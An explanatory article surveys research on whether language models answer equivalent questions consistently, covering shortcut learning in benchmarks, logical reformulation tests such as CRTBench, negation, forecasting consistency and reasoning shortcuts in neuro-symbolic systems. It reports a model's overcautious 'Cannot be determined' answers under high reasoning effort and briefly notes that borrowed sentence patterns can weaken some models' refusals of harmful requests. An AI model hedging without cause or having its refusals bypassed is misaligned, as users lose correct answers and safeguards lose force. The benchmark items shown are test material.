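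To test this in a controlled setting, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on sentences that link pairs such as Paris and France. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or an artist's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. They then changed the words while keeping the grammar, or changed the grammar while keeping the meaning. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers with the fact's own pattern, then the percentage with a pattern from another kind of fact.

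| Wording | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 / 42 | 92 / 51 | 94 / 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 / 40 | 91 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Opposites | 90 / 41 | 90 / 49 | 93 / 56 |
| Random words, same grammar | 24 / 25 | 22 / 27 | 13 / 24 |
| Paraphrase, new grammar | 53 / 44 | 75 / 63 | 84 / 50 |

Replacing words with their opposites barely changed the score, but switching to another sentence pattern roughly halved it. The models had evidently linked sentence patterns to kinds of fact. They usually failed when the words were random, however, so the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is not typical of this experiment. The training sentences were also deliberately vague, with phrases such as "a fundamental association with", so grammar was one of the few clues to which fact a sentence was about. The experiment shows that models can learn to link sentence patterns to kinds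 of fact, but not whether they rely on that link when the meaning of a sentence would be equally useful.

The researchers also tested released models on tasks from a public training collection. The next table shows the results for classifying text as positive, negative or neutral, with familiar patterns first and unfamiliar ones second.

| Model | Synonyms | Opposites | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
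| OLMo 2 7B | 85 / 48 | 46 / 33 | 15 / 14 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 / 33 | 67 / 22 | 83 / 56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 / 44 | 50 / 44 | 25 / 44 |
| GPT-4o | 69 / 36 | 50 / 14 | 50 / 50 |

These figures are much weaker evidence. Shaib and colleagues did not know exactly which patterns each model had seen with which texts, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it did not. When only a few synonyms are changed, a model will naturally do better in the first group than in the second, whatever made the second group hard. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that those models had trained on the collection. They tested no reasoning models, and they also report that borrowed patterns can make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

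### A benchmark that teaches its own shortcut

Generating fresh problems by program, as Apple did, prevents a model from memorising the exact items, but the model can still learn patterns in how the program writes them. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in CLADDER, a generator of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect released in 2023.

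Many of its questions ask whether doing something would make an outcome more likely. Answering them properly requires a description of what causes what, because comparing rates alone can mislead. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of treated patients are severe cases, compared with 20% of untreated patients.

| Share who recover | Mild cases | Severe cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
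| Treated | 90% | 30% | 42% |
| Untreated | 80% | 20% | 68% |

The treatment helps both groups, yet treated patients recover less often overall because more of them were severely ill before treatment. Someone who compared only 42% with 68% would give the wrong answer. But in CLADDER's questions of this type, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" almost always gives the right answer.

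A random forest, a simple classifier built from many decision trees, used surface features of the text to reach 87% accuracy across all question types. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned four open language models that had probably not seen CLADDER. Their accuracy started between 52% and 64%, passed 80% after 2,000 examples and passed 94% after 16,000. Models of different sizes improved at about the same rate. The test questions differed from the training questions, so the models had learned something about the question generator rather than memorizing individual questions.

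Next, the researchers deleted the background conditions and the description of what causes what. Without these, the questions have no unique answer, yet five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. A high score is therefore weak evidence of the ability being tested, as with the medical benchmarks that models could pass without the images.

Clarke and colleagues think the frontier models were most likely trained on CLADDER data and learned its patterns. They cannot confirm this because the companies do not publish their training data. A model could also arrive at the two-number comparison without such training, since it is the obvious guess when a question mentions no other causes. Either way, models with high scores on CLADDER did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with similarly worded questions, which is hard to reconcile with a general ability to reason about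 causes.

### Sensitivity inside a model

The dispute over the kiwis was about whether a detail was really irrelevant. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) used algebra software to prove in advance that the extra details in their problems were irrelevant. One of their physics problems is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and the wording includes the floor area of the laboratory. The answer is ½ × 2 × 6² = 36 joules, and the software checks that floor area does not appear in the formula.

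Their benchmark has 155 such problems, each in four versions that differ only in the irrelevant detail. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 36 joules in all four versions of the floor problem, but it gave that answer a probability about 2.8 times lower with the last floor area than with the first. A test that checked only the answers would miss this violation of invariance.

The researchers called a model sensitive to a problem if the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen was sensitive to 50.0% of 140 problems and Llama 3.1 8B to 22.9%. Only 25 problems affected both models, so the problems alone don't explain the sensitivity. The largest effects came from distractors close to the right answer. In one problem, the right answer was a torque of 6.928 newton-metres, the distractor was 6.9, and the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of more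 than 20,000. Rounding may explain part of this drop, since 6.9 is the right answer to one decimal place.

Before Qwen produced any answer, a linear probe on its internal activity could predict which problems the model was sensitive to, with an AUC of 0.760. A simpler predictor based on the model's uncertainty about its next word reached 0.727. The difference was too small to show that the probe was better, so reading the internal activity added little as a warning system.

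On 20 problems where the detail had a strong effect, the researchers switched off four attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, in one layer of the model. This eliminated the fall in the right answer's probability, whereas random changes of the same size to that layer removed only about 2% of it. In many cases, the detail now raised that probability instead. The four heads clearly contribute to the model's sensitivity to the detail, but switching them off did not remove that sensitivity, which a correct solver would not have.

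## Models that answer equivalent questions differently

People could argue about whether the extra detail in the kiwi problem mattered. A stricter test only restates a question in a logically equivalent form. Gu and Chen published such a test, CRTBench, in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (July 2026). One model got nearly every original question right but contradicted itself in more than a third of cases when the question was restated. The method also works for questions whose answers nobody knows yet, such as forecasts.

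### One question in five forms

CRTBench has 350 families of five questions each. A model must answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". One family starts with a rule, "If it is raining, then the ground is wet", and the fact that it is raining.

| Version | Wording | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Is the ground wet?" | Yes |
| Passive voice | "Is the ground made wet?" | Yes |
| Contrapositive | The rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" | Yes |
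| Negation flip | "Is the ground not wet?" | No |
| Double negation | "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" | Yes |

A rule "if P, then Q" and its contrapositive, "if not Q, then not P", are true in exactly the same circumstances. The passive version is a control because it changes the grammar but not the logic.

Gu and Chen count a family as consistent only if the model gets all five answers right. This standard is stricter than logical consistency, because a model that answered "Yes" to the flipped question about the rain and "No" to the other four would be wrong every time without contradicting itself.

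It also means that the consistency score can never exceed accuracy on the original questions, since the original is one of the five versions. A gap between the two scores is therefore unsurprising on its own. A fairer baseline is a model that answers each version as accurately as the original, with independent errors. If its accuracy is a, it gets all five versions right with probability a⁵, which is 94.6% for a = 0.989.

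| Model | Original question right | All five right, if errors were independent | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 94.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 69.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 77.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 85.4% | 89.4% |
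| o4-mini | 98.6% | 93.2% | 96.9% |

Only GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning fall below the baseline. The other five are above it, probably because those models' errors cluster in the same families. o4-mini, a reasoning model, has a gap of less than two points.

Independent errors would explain about four points of GPT-5.4-mini's gap of nearly 39 points. The rest arises because some restatements were much harder for the model than the original. Its answers to the contrapositive and the original matched in 72.4% of families, compared with 84.6% for double negation and 98.7% for the passive. It answered the original correctly in 346 families but all five versions correctly in only 211, so it contradicted its own correct answer in at least 135 families (38.6%).

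*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tests 18 models on 493 sets of about four related questions each. GPT-4.1 had the highest consistency, at 46.7%, with an accuracy of 83.0%. If a set counts as consistent only when every answer is right, a model with that accuracy and independent errors would be consistent on about 49% of sets, so GPT-4.1 is inconsistent roughly as often as its accuracy would lead one to expect.

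Unlike CRTBench, *InvariantBench* compares models with people. People were fully consistent across equivalent versions of its problems more than 98% of the time, the best models more than 48% of the time, and most models less than 5% of the time.

### What more reasoning changed

OpenAI lets users set how much GPT-5.4 reasons before it answers. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%. A prompt telling it to think step by step raised the score only to 61.7%, an increase within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% with or without reasoning, but reasoning changed where it failed.

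| Area of logic (50 families each) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-step inference | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |

The number of inconsistent families fell from 43 to 7 outside the quantifier questions but rose from 4 to 40 among them, so the total stayed at 47.

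The new errors were all answers of "Cannot be determined". GPT-5.4 gave this answer to 5 of the 250 quantifier questions without reasoning and to 119 with high reasoning effort. All 119 were wrong according to the answer key. The model never wrongly answered "Yes" or "No" to these questions. Gu and Chen call this overcautious hedging.

### Whether "all" implies "some"

Some of that caution may have been justified. In traditional logic, "All unicorns are hairy" implies "Some unicorns are hairy", because a statement about all unicorns presupposes that there are some. Modern logic writes the two statements as

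∀x (Ux → Hx) and ∃x (Ux ∧ Hx)

If no unicorns exist, "All unicorns are P" is true and "Some unicorns are P" is false, so the first does not imply the second. In strict modern logic, the answer to "All S are P. Are some S P?" should therefore be "Cannot be determined".

In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow traditional or modern logic. Traditional logic accepts 24 forms of syllogism, nine of which modern logic rejects because they assume that the things in question exist. GPT-5 accepted the other 15 forms and rejected those nine every time, whether or not the things existed, and OpenAI's o3 did almost the same. Reasoning training pushed models toward modern logic. Qwen3-8B followed it on 65% to 70% of the English questions without its reasoning mode and on about 97% with it. GPT-5.4 might have made the same shift when it reasoned for longer,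 and its answers would then have been wrong under an answer key based on traditional logic.

It isn't known whether CRTBench's key makes this assumption. Gu and Chen print no example of a quantifier family, and they planned to release their data only after the paper was accepted. They write that the model treated valid "universal/existential inferences" as undetermined, which suggests that the key may make the assumption. But o4-mini failed at most 11 families in the whole benchmark. If it interprets "all" as strictly as o3 does, few families can depend on the traditional reading.

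Even a faulty answer key would excuse only part of the result. Modern logic may explain why GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined", but a model that followed it throughout would give the same answer to every equivalent version of a question. GPT-5.4 gave that answer 119 times, to 24 of the 50 original quantifier questions, 38 of the double negations, 26 of the negation flips, 26 of the versions with a reworded quantifier and only 5 of the contrapositives. At most 5 families can therefore have received it in all five versions, so at least 35 of the 50 contain a contradiction under either logic.

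### Limits of the benchmark

Gu and Chen generated the questions from templates and checked them by hand, but did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed. They used one main prompt. They ran the models in April 2026, so newer models may do better. With 50 families per area, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, but the changes in nested negation and quantifiers are far larger.

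The benchmark only partly isolates the logical operation behind each failure, though Gu and Chen argue that it does. In a family about whether cats are mammals, the version called "contrapositive" asks whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect, which is a reasonable question but not a contrapositive. The figures by operation also don't seem to match their definition, which is the share of families in which the model answered both the original question and the restatement correctly. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort answered 38 double negations wrong, which would limit its score to 89% under that definition, but the paper gives 95.4%. The figures fit if they show how often the two answers agreed, right or wrong.

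English negative questions are also ambiguous. The usual answer to "Is it not the case that cats are mammals?" is "Yes", although the literal answer is "No". On the usual reading, "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" means "The ground is dry, isn't it?", and the right answer becomes "No". The capital letters favour the literal reading, but some of the failures on double negation may come from ordinary English usage. Gu and Chen write that people also find stacked negations hard, though much less so than models do, but they did not test their questions on people.

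### Naming something that is not the answer

The models in CRTBench handled a single negation well, with at least 92% agreement on the flipped questions, but they only had to swap "Yes" and "No". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (October 2026) reported much worse results for open questions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be correct. The same answer can't be right for both a question and its negation.

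The researchers built 105,048 examples from six existing benchmarks, covering facts, logical puzzles and questions about pictures. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" and counted only cases where the model had answered the original question correctly.

| Model | Changed its answer under negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4% |
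| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% |

The remaining cases are violations, at rates from 37.4% to 71.1%. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. People rarely ask such questions, so a model might treat "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it. Yoon and colleagues checked that the wording was unambiguous, but that doesn't show that people would always answer it literally.

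They also found that models were more likely to repeat their original answer to the negated question when they were more confident of it, although knowing the answer should make it easier to exclude. Models had default answers to negated questions. For example, a model that defaults to Paris is correct when the question is about Spain but wrong when it is about France. Models changed their answers much less often when the default was the answer they had to avoid.

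This is close to a shortcut in the sense used here, because naming the favourite answer works on most questions and fails when the favourite is wrong. Yoon and colleagues traced the process inside four models. In Gemma 3 12B, some attention heads attended less to "Spain", which weakened recall of Madrid, while other heads strengthened the general idea of a capital, and certain neurons raised the probability of favoured cities. The negation produced a similar change in activity at the end of the prompt for all kinds of questions. Subtracting that change brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of the cases where the model had avoided it. The network apparently makes Madrid less likely without checking whether its final answer is Madrid, so it can still output a strongly supported answer.

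### Larger models that break more rules

Comparing final answers doesn't show how close a model came to giving a different one. Richardson and colleagues, whose rescaled consistency score appeared earlier, used probabilities instead. Their September 2026 study tested 12 base models with up to 14 billion parameters. Base models are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants.

For "if a Golden Retriever is a dog, then it is a mammal", they took the probability of "dog" and of "mammal" as the next word after "A Golden Retriever is a". They adjusted each for the number of plausible continuations to get two probabilities, a and b. Treating the two predictions as separate events, the rule fails with probability

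a(1 − b)

Two coin tosses would give a value of ¼, so a model passes if its value is lower. The table shows how often four sizes of Gemma 3 passed this kind of test.

| Constraint | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | 79.7% | 65.1% | 50.8% | 45.2% |
| Transitivity | 81.0% | 69.0% | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| Negation | 18.5% | 15.9% | 18.2% | 19.2% |

The decline with size on the first two rules also appeared in the Llama and Qwen models, apart from a small reversal between the two largest Qwens on transitivity. This decline is less worrying than it looks, because a small model can satisfy the rule mainly by assigning a low probability to the "if" part. For example, a small model with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 passes because 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A larger model with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6 fails because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, even though its answers about Golden Retrievers are more accurate.

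A model also has to divide the next-word probability between "dog" and "mammal", although both are true of a Golden Retriever. If it has learned how people usually describe Golden Retrievers, it will put most of the probability on "dog". The adjustment for plausible continuations reduces this problem but may not remove it. In Gemma 3, the average of b − a fell from 0.17 in the smallest model to −0.24 in the largest, which would be expected if larger models increasingly preferred the specific word. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

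The model did worse than chance on negation at every size. It passes if exactly one of "is a dog" and "is not a dog" has an adjusted probability above one half. Random guessing would pass half the time, but the model passed in fewer than a fifth of cases. Base models seem to predict much the same words after "is" and "is not".

### Equivalent chess positions

Unlike the questions in these tests, most chess positions have no known exact value, but Fluri and colleagues could still check whether Leela Chess Zero, the program mentioned earlier, rated equivalent positions alike. Its estimates range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and the table shows how often they differed between equivalent positions.

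| Change that should not affect the estimate | Differs by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's own recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

The researchers drew 400,000 positions from a database of games for the last three checks. For rotations they had to generate 200,000 positions without pawns, since pawns move in only one direction. Such positions are rare in master games, so they are also unusual for Leela. But Leela also failed on positions from real games. In one position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning, recommended a rook move, and put the chance at 0% once Black had played it.

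Leela's limited search can explain this without a shortcut. Leela examines only some of the possible continuations, so its estimate can change when the search happens to find a strong reply. Letting it search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Random testing understates how many failures exist. In a stronger version of Leela, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly modifies the positions with the worst disagreements found up to nine times as many large disagreements as random testing did.

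Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to decide whether suspects should get bail. Legal experts may disagree about a particular case, but a longer criminal record should never help the suspect. In 78 of 1,560 cases, the model refused bail and then granted it when the researchers made the record worse.

### Forecasts that lose money

Forecasts can't be checked for accuracy until the event happens, but they can be checked for consistency. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of an event and its negation, which should add up to 1. The total was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5. Rewording a question moved GPT-4's forecast by more than 0.2 in 12.5% of cases. They also asked each model the identical question repeatedly, and found that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of shifts this large in either model's rewording test.

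GPT-4 showed large violations of Bayes' rule, P(A | B)·P(B) = P(B | A)·P(A), in 58.8% of cases. This figure can't be compared directly with the 10.9% for negation, because the researchers took the square root of the difference before applying the threshold of 0.2. A difference of 0.04 was therefore enough to count as a large violation.

A forecaster whose probabilities are inconsistent can lose money on bets no matter what happens. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 70% and its negation 50%, and so pays $0.70 and $0.50 for tickets that each pay $1 if they win. Exactly one ticket will win, so the forecaster spends $1.20 to get back $1.

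| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on the event | +$0.30 | −$0.70 |
| Ticket on its negation | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The forecaster loses $0.20 whatever happens, because the two tickets cost $1.20 together and exactly one of them pays $1. With probabilities p and q, the loss is p + q − 1. If p and q add up to less than 1, the forecaster loses by selling both tickets at those prices instead.

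Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a measure that works for ten different rules. They imagine that the forecaster runs a market in which each price moves as someone trades, which limits how much a trader can win. The trader moves the two prices until they add up to $1, at the point that gives the same profit either way. For negation, that guaranteed profit is

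V = −2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

In the example, the trader moves the prices to about $0.60 and $0.40 and earns about $0.04. The measure, V, gives more weight to errors near certainty. The probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 0.10 more than 1, and 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.10 less, but V is about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.06 for the second. Paleka and colleagues count a forecast as failing if V is 0.01 or more.

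### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview on questions whose outcomes became known after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores, with correlations above 0.9 for some consistency checks and little relation for others.

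One of the strongest predictors was the rule for conditional probabilities:

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B)

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten consistency rules, including negation and paraphrase, so passing those checks requires no knowledge of the world. It fails the conditional rule because its probabilities for A and for B given A multiply to 0.25, but its answer for "A and B" is 0.5. A check that a forecaster can't pass with uninformative answers is likely to be a better measure of skill.

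The correlation comes from a modest number of forecasters, and a generally better model may be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, so the result doesn't cover the poorest ones. To test whether consistency itself improves accuracy, they built a program that adjusts a model's forecasts until related answers agree. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules the program targeted, but not on other rules, and they were no more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had earlier seen a similar pattern when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation. Large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

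Repairing inconsistent answers seems to work better on logic questions than on forecasts. The method in *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* looks for contradictory answers from a model and revises them. Across 17 models, it raised consistency by an average of 6.6 points and accuracy by 2.8. If most answers in a set are right, they can help correct one that contradicts them. But related forecasts may all rest on the same mistaken view of the world, and making them agree doesn't correct that view.

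Later work by some of the same researchers makes the link between consistency and accuracy less certain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2026) describes many ways in which information from after the supposed forecasting date can leak into tests of forecasting accuracy, and questions how well the scores carry over to real forecasting. Consistency checks avoid this leakage because they need no outcomes, but testing whether they predict accuracy still requires measuring accuracy. The 2024 study also released 3,000 checks on forecasts for 2028, so it will eventually be possible to test the link on questions that were open at the time.

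### From a contradiction to its cause

If a model contradicts itself on equivalent questions, at least one of its answers is wrong. The contradiction also proves that the model isn't applying a single coherent rule based only on meaning, since such a rule would give equivalent questions consistent answers. But it doesn't identify the cause, because many different cues, or noise, can produce the same contradiction.

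GPT-5.4 may have failed on double negations because it treats any "NOT" as a reason to answer "No", because it loses count of the negations, or because it reads the question as an ordinary English speaker would. These explanations predict different errors. A model that answers "No" whenever it sees "NOT" would fail on two negations but succeed on three, because three negations leave the statement negated. A model that loses count would make errors on both. Gu and Chen give the failure rates on negation but not the direction of the errors, so their results don't show which explanation is correct. The high scores on the passive voice make it unlikely that every change of wording causes the models to fail.

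In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked 18 small models, with up to 9 billion parameters, whether one statement about a relationship entails or contradicts another. Llama 3.2 1B answered "entailment" every time. It correctly judged that "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", but it also judged that "Alice is married to Bob" entails "Alice is married to Alice". Twelve of the 18 models detected fewer than 1% of the contradictions.

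The researchers then added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, calculated from the difference between its activity when it answered correctly and when it answered incorrectly. This mostly made the model more likely to answer "contradiction", regardless of how the sentences were related. It now got every contradiction right, but when the researchers applied the same change to questions it had already answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because it called many valid inferences contradictions.

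## Models that satisfy the logic with the wrong concepts

Contradictory answers prove that a model has made a mistake, but consistency is much weaker evidence that it is right. Some systems cannot break their rules because engineers build the rules in, yet these systems can still misinterpret their inputs.

A neuro-symbolic system has two parts. A neural network looks at the input and names the concepts in it, such as a red light or a handwritten 3. Fixed logical rules then derive the answer from those concepts. A rule for a self-driving car might be

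pedestrian or red light → stop

Suppose the network labels every pedestrian as a red light. The car still stops whenever it should and never breaks the rule. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the network fits the training answers as well as any network could, but its concepts don't match the real ones. In their example of the danger, an ambulance reuses the same network with an extra rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency, so it would ignore pedestrians then too.

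Training permits this because engineers usually supply the right answers but not the right concepts. DeepProbLog, one such system, gets the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the readings that lead to it. If two handwritten digits between 0 and 4 have the sum 5, then

p(5) = p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) + p(3, 2) + p(4, 1)

The loss is −log p(5), which is 0 whenever the four terms add up to 1, no matter which of them is large.

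### Three ways to read four sums

Suppose a system can read only the digits 0 to 4 and is trained on four kinds of handwritten digit pairs, each labelled with its sum. The network must read 0 and 1 correctly to satisfy 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1. For the other three digits, three combinations of readings are possible.

| Pair in the images | Reads 2, 3, 4 correctly | Reads them as 3, 2, 3 | Reads them as 4, 1, 2 |
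|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 (training sum 5) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 2 and 4 (training sum 6) | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 3 and 4 (new pair) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

All three systems add correctly and none contradicts itself. Each gives the same total when the two digits change places, and for any four digits its answers satisfy

f(a, b) + f(c, d) = f(a, d) + f(c, b)

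A tester who only compared the answers with one another would find nothing wrong with the system that answers 3 for the new pair.

Real networks fail in much the same way. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) trained three neuro-symbolic systems on selected sums of the digits 0 to 4. All three got at least 90% of the sums right on combinations seen in training, but identified only about 43% of the digits correctly. On new combinations of the same digits, their accuracy on sums was barely above zero. The systems also assigned high confidence to the digits they misidentified.

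### New traffic rules

Changing the rules can expose misread concepts even if the images stay the same. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a collection of tasks for measuring this. On one task, which uses computer-generated street scenes, the researchers tested five kinds of model under the ordinary traffic rules and under the ambulance rules. The results are F1 scores, which are lowered by both missed and false detections and equal 1 for a perfect model.

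| Model | Concepts | Actions, ordinary rules | Actions, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Concept-bottleneck model | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Network built on CLIP | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The first two models have the traffic rules built in. The concept-bottleneck model predicts named concepts but learns how to map them to an action, and it was the only model given some concept labels. CLIP is an image model pretrained on pictures and captions.

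Every model did worse under the ambulance rules, but their concept scores did not reliably predict how much worse. The CLIP network had the lowest concept score and lost the least. This may be partly because the last two models don't output concepts, so the researchers had to extract them with a method that adds noise. The score is also an average over all concepts, so it doesn't show which ones a model gets wrong. Some errors, such as confusing pedestrians with red lights, matter a great deal under the ambulance rules, and others may not matter.

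### Counting the readings in advance

The number of readings that fit a task depends on its rules and training data, so researchers can count them before training anything. If α is a possible reading, g the true concepts in a training example and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer, then the count is

number of readings α for which β(α(g)) = β(g) in every training example

In the digit example, a model could read each of the five digits as any of five values, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 readings. The four sums eliminate all but three of these. A count above 1 means at least one reasoning shortcut exists.

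The count rises if the network processes both digits together, because its label for the same 2 can then depend on the neighbouring digit. Two such digits can sum to 0 in one way, to 1 in two ways, to 5 in four ways and to 6 in three ways. The training pairs therefore allow 1 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 readings instead of three.

Marconato and colleagues tested the effect on the full addition task, with all 100 pairs of digits from 0 to 9 in the training data. Of the networks that fitted the sums almost perfectly, between 83% and 100% had learned a reasoning shortcut, depending on the system. When the design made the network read each digit separately, none had.

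So reasoning shortcuts can occur without missing data or a spurious correlation. Another example is deciding whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd. Flipping any two bits doesn't change the answer, and neither does reordering all three. Even if the training data include all eight combinations, a network can flip none or two of the bits (four ways) and put them in any order (six ways), so 24 ways of reading the bits give the right answers. Bortolotti and colleagues obtained this figure with countrss, a program that turns the condition above into a logical formula and counts its solutions with a standard solver. With only one training example, the count rose to 192.

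countrss works only if each image determines its concepts and the concepts determine the answer. For larger tasks it may have to estimate the count. A high count also doesn't reveal which reading a network will learn, since training may favour some over others.

### Removing the wrong readings

Any one of the following changes would leave only the correct reading in the digit example:

- Labelling the images of 2. The sums then determine 3 and 4.
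- Training on products as well as sums. The product 2 × 3 = 6 rules out the reading 4, 1, 2, which gives 4. The product 2 × 4 = 8 rules out 3, 2, 3, which gives 9.
- Requiring the network to reconstruct each image from its reading, together with details of the handwriting. Different digits then need different readings. The reading 3, 2, 3 gives 2 and 4 the same value, and 4, 1, 2 gives 1 and 3 the same value.

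On a small set of digit pairs, Marconato and colleagues found that training on both sums and products, rather than sums alone, raised the concept F1 score of all three of their systems from about 0% to at least 98%. But this remedy needs a second task that depends on the same concepts, and many applications don't have one.

The other remedies were less reliable. In a harder test, the training data contained 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network could swap even digits for odd ones and still get every sum right. The table shows concept F1 scores for DeepProbLog and two systems that penalise a network for breaking the rules. All three read each digit separately.

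| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Some concept labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward for using all digits equally | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Labels and equal use | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

Semantic Loss had an F1 score above 99% on the sums in every row, so that score could not be used to tell whether a remedy had worked. Reconstruction alone probably failed because a network can swap digits while keeping them all distinct. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries of this kind. In its example with four digits, swapping 1 and 2 satisfies every sum and keeps the four digits distinct.

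Labelling the concepts directly is the only general remedy, but it is expensive. On real dashcam images, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 score from 39% to 61% but lowered its score for predicted actions from 71% to 68%. Some of the labels were poor.

An easier aim is to make the system report its uncertainty. BEARS, the method in Marconato and colleagues' 2024 paper, trains several networks that all fit the answers but disagree about the concepts, and then averages them. With the three readings from the digit example, averaging would leave 0 and 1 certain and split the probability for a 2 between 2, 3 and 4. On the real digits, BEARS cut the gap between DeepProbLog's confidence in its readings and their accuracy from 69 to 37 points. It can't identify the correct reading, but it shows people where a label would help most. On a task with coloured shapes, 50 labels chosen this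 way raised concept accuracy above 90%, compared with about 75% for labels chosen at random.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, covers many more remedies and an impossibility result on bounding the risk of reasoning shortcuts.

### Looking for truth with the negation rule

Language models have no separate layer of rules, but researchers have used a rule of logic to search for what a model knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out whether a model internally treats a claim as true, without relying on its written answers or on labelled examples. They wrote each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the model's internal activity for both versions. They then trained a linear probe to turn that activity into a probability that the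 version is true, using the loss

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

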